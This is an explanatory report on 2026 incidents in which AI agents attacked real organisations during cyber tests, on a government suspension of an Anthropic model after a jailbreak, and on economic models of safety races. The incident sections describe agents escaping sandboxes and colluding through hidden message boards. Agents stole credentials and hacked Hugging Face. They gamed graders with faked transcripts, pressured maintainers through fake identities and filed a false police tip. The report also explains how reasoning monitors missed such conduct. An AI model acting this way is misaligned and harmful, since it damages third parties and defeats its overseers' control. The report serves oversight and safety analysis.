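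The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source at the company says that it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

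At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of it. He did cite laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Just Security observed that the government had not published the order or the reason for it.

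Anthropic wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, in which a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

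In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, gave Congress a broader reason for the order. He denied that a phone call had caused it and said that it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). The explanations are compatible, because a hole in Fable's filters would matter most if it gave foreign users the abilities of Mythos 5. But the detailed public description of the hole comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make it sound minor.

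Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government broader early access to its models, as well as staff time and computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had used the two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

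The suspension made Anthropic's best products unavailable for more than two weeks while the company was preparing to go public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described as unprecedented the use of export controls on AI models and access to them. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Members of Congress demanded to know the legal basis for the restrictions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office.

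Anthropic's own warnings probably made matters worse. It had said repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release, so officials had grounds to treat any gap in Fable's filters as serious. But the administration had already fought Anthropic over military use of its models and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Security officials then came to trust Anthropic less because of its additions to the Mythos access list, and the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Sacks denied any link between the order and the military dispute. Without the order's internal history, nobody can tell how much Anthropic's warnings contributed to the penalty.

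### The incentive to look less dangerous

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. That gives companies a reason to withhold alarming results. Their own safety policies give them another, because those policies impose expensive duties once a model crosses a capability threshold. A company may therefore prefer to test less thoroughly or to treat an ambiguous result as a pass.

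An older example from Meta shows how weak elicitation can hide a model's abilities. The company tested its models' cyber abilities without letting them reason in writing or use tools, and inferred that they were far from dangerous. When other researchers allowed both, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%, according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. In the next version of the test, Meta acknowledged the limitation but kept the method. An outsider can't tell from the result whether Meta wanted a low score or just didn't put in the work.

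The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold in July 2026 was more about how to interpret the threshold than about effort. The agents had used at least one zero-day to escape and more to enter Hugging Face, so Newton thought they seemed to meet the framework's criterion of exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems. He asked OpenAI about this and got no answer. The company told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

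On a strict reading, the intrusion doesn't prove that the agents can succeed against many hardened systems. The attack took one route, and Hugging Face's engineers described the individual weaknesses in their systems as familiar ones that a capable human could have exploited. The agents launched the attack from an outside service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone.

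Mowshowitz, agreeing with Maxime Fournes of the campaign group Pause AI, argued that the burden of proof was on OpenAI, which had to assume that the model was Critical and stop development unless it could show tests in which the model had tried and failed to break hardened targets. OpenAI accepted a similar burden for Astra in August, when it acted before it had proof that the model was Critical. Mowshowitz also wrote that the framework didn't apply to the July model because OpenAI intended to use that model only internally. This seems to conflict with the framework's text, under which the Critical duties begin during development.

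A Critical finding in July would have required OpenAI to halt development under the framework. OpenAI paused training anyway, so its silence on the threshold is weak evidence that it was avoiding that requirement. It also later declared Astra Critical, which a company determined to avoid the rating would not have done. By then, however, the safeguards were nearly ready and the release was two days away. In November the Critical rating appeared in a headline about a new product, GPT-6 Cyber.

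Companies have reason to claim both that their models are very capable and that the danger is manageable. In its post on Fable's return, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that Fable 5, built on the same underlying model, offered no unique offensive abilities. Both statements can be true, because Fable has stronger filters. They also serve Anthropic's interests, since it is selling Mythos 5 to defenders while reassuring the government about Fable.

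### Felony Bench

By late summer, people were joking about break-ins as if they were benchmark results. The satirical website Felony Bench listed 17 cases in which AI models under test had attacked real organisations, eight each for Anthropic and OpenAI and one for Meta, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests*. When Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, Willison wrote that Gemini had "finally caught up". Another satirical piece, *Taking AI labs to task on gimmicky social benchmarks is fair*, defined the score as the number of felonies a company would like to disclose to avoid seeming to fall behind.

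The joke is not evidence that any company disclosed a break-in to keep up with a rival. The tally is also badly skewed, because it includes only cases that a company finds in its own records and publishes. Anthropic discovered its first three cases when it checked old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that never checked would have no cases in the tally. For this reason, Mowshowitz argued that the public should take care not to punish companies for disclosing incidents, so that they remain better off sharing information than hiding it.

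### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A sincere warning can also help sell the product, so it is hard to infer a company's motive from the text of its announcement, and especially from the tone. Klingebiel criticised OpenAI for blaming its model, while Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for blaming its test setup and placing too little blame on its models. Either company may have chosen its explanation because it was convenient or because it was true.

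What a company gives up is more informative. Restricting a model can create demand for it, so a company gives up less than it appears to by limiting a release. Abandoning a finished model, or halting a training run while rivals continue, is much harder to turn into sales. A disclosure is also more informative if it includes facts that are both embarrassing and unimpressive. Anthropic reported that its models had got into real companies through weak passwords and unprotected access points, after a misunderstanding had left the test connected to the internet. Break-ins this simple do little to show hacking skill, and the misunderstanding reflects even worse on Anthropic's management.

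Outsiders could also compare what a company tells different audiences. If it tells legislators that a model is a grave danger but tells investors and customers that the risk is under control, at least one of those accounts is probably sales talk. The best evidence would be drafts of the company's announcements, showing who wrote them and which passages they cut. Hutchins joked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not the marketing team. OpenAI's drafts from July would show how much of its announcement the marketing team wrote.

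## What went wrong in the cyber tests of 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI have each published a detailed account of agents that attacked real people or organisations during cyber tests in 2026. OpenAI had blocked internet access, but its agents broke through the block. Anthropic believed access was blocked, but it was open. AISI had deliberately allowed access.

### OpenAI's early warnings

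OpenAI's problems began in training, two months before the intrusion into Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried to get online through the internal server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

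Four days later, an agent that needed a missing scientific file guessed that another agent might have it and left a note on the same server asking for a copy. The agents were supposed to be working separately, but others soon found notes like this and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for downloading packages.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Six weeks before the July attack, agents in another training run used other people's Hugging Face accounts, with login tokens the users had accidentally exposed online, and set up a small relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected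 to the attack.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the internal network. The staff who responded traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were also using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

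That day was OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion, because its staff knew which test was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing. But the agents kept their access for another week, until their own traffic took the server offline late on 4 July.

The outage led to a more thorough investigation. On 5 July responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with scripts that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' logins. By 6 July they had a rebuilt server running, had blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, and had reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

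According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The repairs therefore addressed particular flaws in the server, but not the agents' habit of looking for new flaws and telling one another about them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), an agent reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. By that evening, agents had also worked out a new way to leave messages there.

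On 8 July, OpenAI began ExploitGym experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, according to Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of that training happened while the earlier message board was in use.

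Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the new board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of theirs on to others. Agents with little computing budget left came under pressure to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others useful information.

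On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents used logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running their own commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours after taking control of a process on one server, they had administrator-level access in several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board at its height, more than 90% joined quickly.

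The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took passwords and keys for other internal services, as well as some private data. On 13 July they altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached a released product. Outside Hugging Face, agents took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used someone else's account at a storage company to hold files for the attack.

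OpenAI had still not noticed the attack when it slowed. Wijk and colleagues say it slowed because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July and because the agents had found little at Hugging Face that helped with their tests.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

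On 19 July an alert flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Agents had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure that day, some of them using material that earlier agents had left on the package server. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI published its first account of the incident on 21 July.

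After agents first gained internet access on the rebuilt server, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that they were getting out. It found its connection to the Hugging Face attack only because agents had also attacked OpenAI.

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI monitors read agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. It claims that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because these agents wrote openly about cheating. But staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI now tells staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

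### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym's designers had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked its own results and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. But those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may have been solvable, but the figures suggest that agents looked for other routes mainly when they could not make progress on the intended one. A better set of tasks would probably have kept many agents away from the board.

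Training had also taught the agents to look for unintended ways to solve tasks. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that models had sometimes been rewarded for such solutions. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into where the original was stored, copied the answer and received full credit. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time directly and was rewarded too. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common during the run. The agents' more serious unauthorised communication also rose sharply, although the overall rate stayed about the same.

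OpenAI attributes the July incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Its claim that the combination was rare is hard to accept, because OpenAI also reports that all three elements appeared in training runs in May.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to the tasks, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

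According to the investigators, the agents had little need to steal flags. Greenblatt, one of them, wrote that within four hours agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, which could produce the flag for any task. But the agents knew from the ExploitGym paper that an AI judge checks transcripts for use of the intended flaw, and they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scoring did the same. They therefore thought they needed to make a stolen flag look like an honest one, so they searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might show how the scoring worked.

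This explains more of the agents' behaviour than a search for answers does, including the large amount of work they put into faking transcripts. Still, the agents downloaded private files from Hugging Face that belonged to another cyber benchmark, CyberGym, which could have contained answers as well as clues about scoring. With 700 agents involved, some may only have been looking for answers.

The difference affects what would prevent another attack. A company can keep the answers out of reach if agents are only trying to get them. But agents trying to fool the scorer could target the scoring program, the transcripts and anyone who might hold information about them.

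The two reports also appear to conflict on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts the investigators received. According to both reports, the agents were trying to deceive automated scoring and made little or no effort to deceive people.

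The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside the scope of their test. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers.

Neither report is a complete and independent account. The outside investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the dates they would study and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

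### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the break-ins occurred in six of them. Dividing six by 141,006 would not show how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them, because the internet was not necessarily open in every run. That calculation would need the number of runs in which it was.

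All three break-ins happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, the outside testing firm. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked the connection carefully enough or watched the runs as they happened. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

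Each break-in involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website's address. It attacked the real company in four separate runs, taking passwords and gaining access to several hundred rows of data. The model recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from it to get further into the company's systems.
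- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic ran these models without the filters and monitoring it uses in public products, but kept their safety training. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models worked alone and did not have to break out of a sandbox.

### The fourth break-in

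Anthropic's first search missed a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the case on 10 September. Anthropic said it had used an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts, and that the agent had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed the missing runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

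Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A quick search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. METR (2026) wrote on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no agent hacking an outside party, and promised a fuller report. Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for that report before concluding that no such hacking occurred.

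### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had written that the systems they were attacking were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence.

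Anthropic had by then tested the explanation on Mythos 5. It restarted the model from various points in the original run and changed the evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the steps that had led to them. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

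Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it also identifies a second problem, recklessness, because the models were willing to cause harm to finish a task. The false instructions still mattered, since without them the model would have had less reason to talk about a simulation. But they don't fully explain why it ignored so much evidence against them.

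Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. The research model had stopped by itself, which made it look the most responsible in July. But it usually continued when Anthropic reran the later part of its attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

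Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In the capture-the-flag version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after writing that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. The tests therefore can't establish how the models would act on the real internet.

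The experiments also exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. One type that Anthropic tried, which checks transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch this behaviour reliably. OpenAI says a monitor would have caught its agents, but they discussed their cheating openly. The same may not be true of a model that keeps writing that its targets are fake.

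By the end of August, Anthropic had also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited various faults in the setup of their sandboxes, but that none of these led to a break-in outside the sandboxes.

### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

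In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages intended to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A maintainer rejected the proposed change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only the alertness of the people involved had prevented it.

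The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, the alert came from a general security tool, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous, because AISI ran it more often (43 times, compared with 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol), and most of the actions weren't independent, since they came from one agent pursuing a single plan.

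Counting runs rather than actions would be fairer. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs had been independent. But one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run could therefore cause misconduct in later ones. AISI also set up the instructions wrongly in some runs, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the test. A fair comparison would give each model the same correct instructions and prevent runs from affecting one another.

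Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI partly accepts this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. But faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

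On 4 August, the same day as AISI, a second outside testing organisation reported break-in attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Google, Meta and the shared contractor

Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, and the Felony Bench tally includes one case involving a Meta model. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and argues that the problem lies in the supply chain for tests.

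That argument is strong for Anthropic's cases. The same contractor built all four tests, and in all four the agents were online despite being told they weren't. A single mistake of this kind can produce break-ins by several models, and by several companies' models if the contractor reuses its setup. Such cases are evidence that several companies can depend on the same unchecked connection, but they should not count as independent evidence that AI models tend to attack real organisations.

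The contractor's mistake does not explain everything that followed. Anthropic could have tested the connection itself, and it wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The models also responded differently once they had signs that their targets were real. A shared contractor can't explain OpenAI's case, where agents broke out of the company's own sandbox, or AISI's, where internet access was deliberate.

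### Anthropic's October disclosures

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, some involving the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude used basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms without permission and got around restrictions on public data. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description.

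Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were less severe than some earlier incidents. That is consistent with its September search, which found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins. But the false tip, which an agent submitted by filling in a web form, shows how little hacking skill an agent needs to cause trouble once it is online. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access for models during the testing phase of training.

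METR had agreed to investigate the four break-ins, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It published two other reports on Anthropic that autumn, separate from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's report of 5 November examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

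The table compares the incidents that testers have published the most detail about. The delay runs from when the unauthorised activity started to when the tester discovered it. For OpenAI, it starts on 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet, although agents had first got out in May.

| Tester | Internet access | Safeguards | Who noticed | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | Blocked, but agents broke through | Filters off, refusals reduced | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | 11 days | Agents took private code, passwords and some internal data |
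| Anthropic, with Irregular (first three break-ins) | Open by mistake | Filters and monitoring off, safety training kept | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about three months | Agents took passwords and reached company data; malicious code ran on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, with Irregular (fourth break-in) | Open by mistake | Cyber filters off | Anthropic, after collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months | An agent broke into outside systems |
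| AISI | Open on purpose | Cyber filters off | AISI's security team | Up to three days | AISI found no resulting real-world harm; agents deceived and pressured real people |

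## What do models of technology races predict about safety?

A company racing a competitor may skip a safety check it would otherwise make. Economists and AI researchers had studied this possibility in mathematical models for more than a decade before the break-ins of 2026. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and much of the later work extends or criticises it.

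### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster. The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team.

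A team values winning with a working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins and avoids disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss the team feels because the rival won. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without disliking each other, for example if they would lose most of the market by coming second.

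Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the trailing team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the trailing team expects s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. That is then its chance of success, and success is worth 1, so it expects slightly less than s − d.

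Overtaking is worthwhile if s − d is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The trailing team's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it loses and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the trailing team would do better by overtaking, with an expected payoff of almost 0.4 compared with 0.3 from losing.

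The leader wins in both examples, but it has to give up most of its safety to stay ahead. The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure real companies on these scales. The model's useful prediction is that a narrower lead or greater enmity makes the winner less safe.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found a similar effect in a model where firms divide limited resources between safety and speed in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts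 them towards speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### Does it help to know a rival's capabilities?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know different amounts about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
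|---|---:|---:|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the first column, the danger rises with each extra piece of information the teams have. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak. But in the second column, where enmity is lower and cutting corners counts for more than capability, public information is safer than private information.

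This is relevant to the cyber scores that companies publish, because a company can compare its own results with a rival's to see how close the race is. In the model, knowing this is dangerous if the two are nearly level. Real scores indicate the companies' relative positions less accurately than the model assumes, and they don't show what precautions a rival takes.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the result depends on how much luck is involved. In the older model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. In their model, a higher score only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 73% when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches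 d/e, as in the older model.

When luck matters a lot, cutting corners barely improves a team's chances. Public information about teams' capabilities is then safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far behind compete less hard. When small leads are nearly decisive, public information can be more dangerous, because teams that learn they are closely matched drop their precautions. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, with enmity of 0.9, public information became more dangerous than private information when decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead matters, reached about 6.

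Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, was a real and public success, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, but they do suggest that an exaggerated claim can provoke a rival as much as a true one.

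Cyber testing seems closer to the less decisive kind of race, because a lead on a benchmark can disappear within weeks and a security customer can buy from two companies at once. But a company that expects the first very powerful model to bring a lasting advantage would see the race as more decisive, and might take more risks for a small lead.

### Watching a rival slow down

In the models so far, each team makes one decision. If a race unfolds over time, companies can also use information about their rivals to respond to what those rivals do.

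In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that develop a technology until they stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would if its rival stood still. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

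Faster news doesn't always help. Each firm would prefer to stop second, and quick news reduces what it loses by waiting for the other to go first. If the firms only partly trust each other to behave rationally, somewhat faster news can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, although much faster news restores it.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, while a firm can develop at any speed up to 1. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

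The outcome depends on how the level of danger, which they summarise in one number, compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, the firms race, because the extra profit is worth the risk.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
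- Above 1, unconditional racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

In this model, greater danger produces more restraint because a disaster would ruin both firms, but secrecy weakens that restraint. If a firm can hide new models for six months, and safety research moves at half the firm's top speed, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, could shorten that delay. A score published at a model's release helps less, because the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

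### When companies underinvest in safety

Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually cut safety to get ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. All three were at OpenAI at the time, and they argued that these pressures were weaker for AI companies. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, and even its developer may be unable to measure this. Regulators act slowly and lack information. An AI system may cause more damage than its developer could pay for, and it may harm people who never bought it. The last point applies to the cyber tests, since Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack on it.

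For Askell and colleagues, companies cooperate on safety if each keeps up an acceptable level of precautions. They can go on competing in everything else. Whether a company cooperates depends on its payoffs and on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose the payoffs to one company are as follows:

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company takes care | 8 | 0 |
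| Company cuts corners | 10 | 3 |

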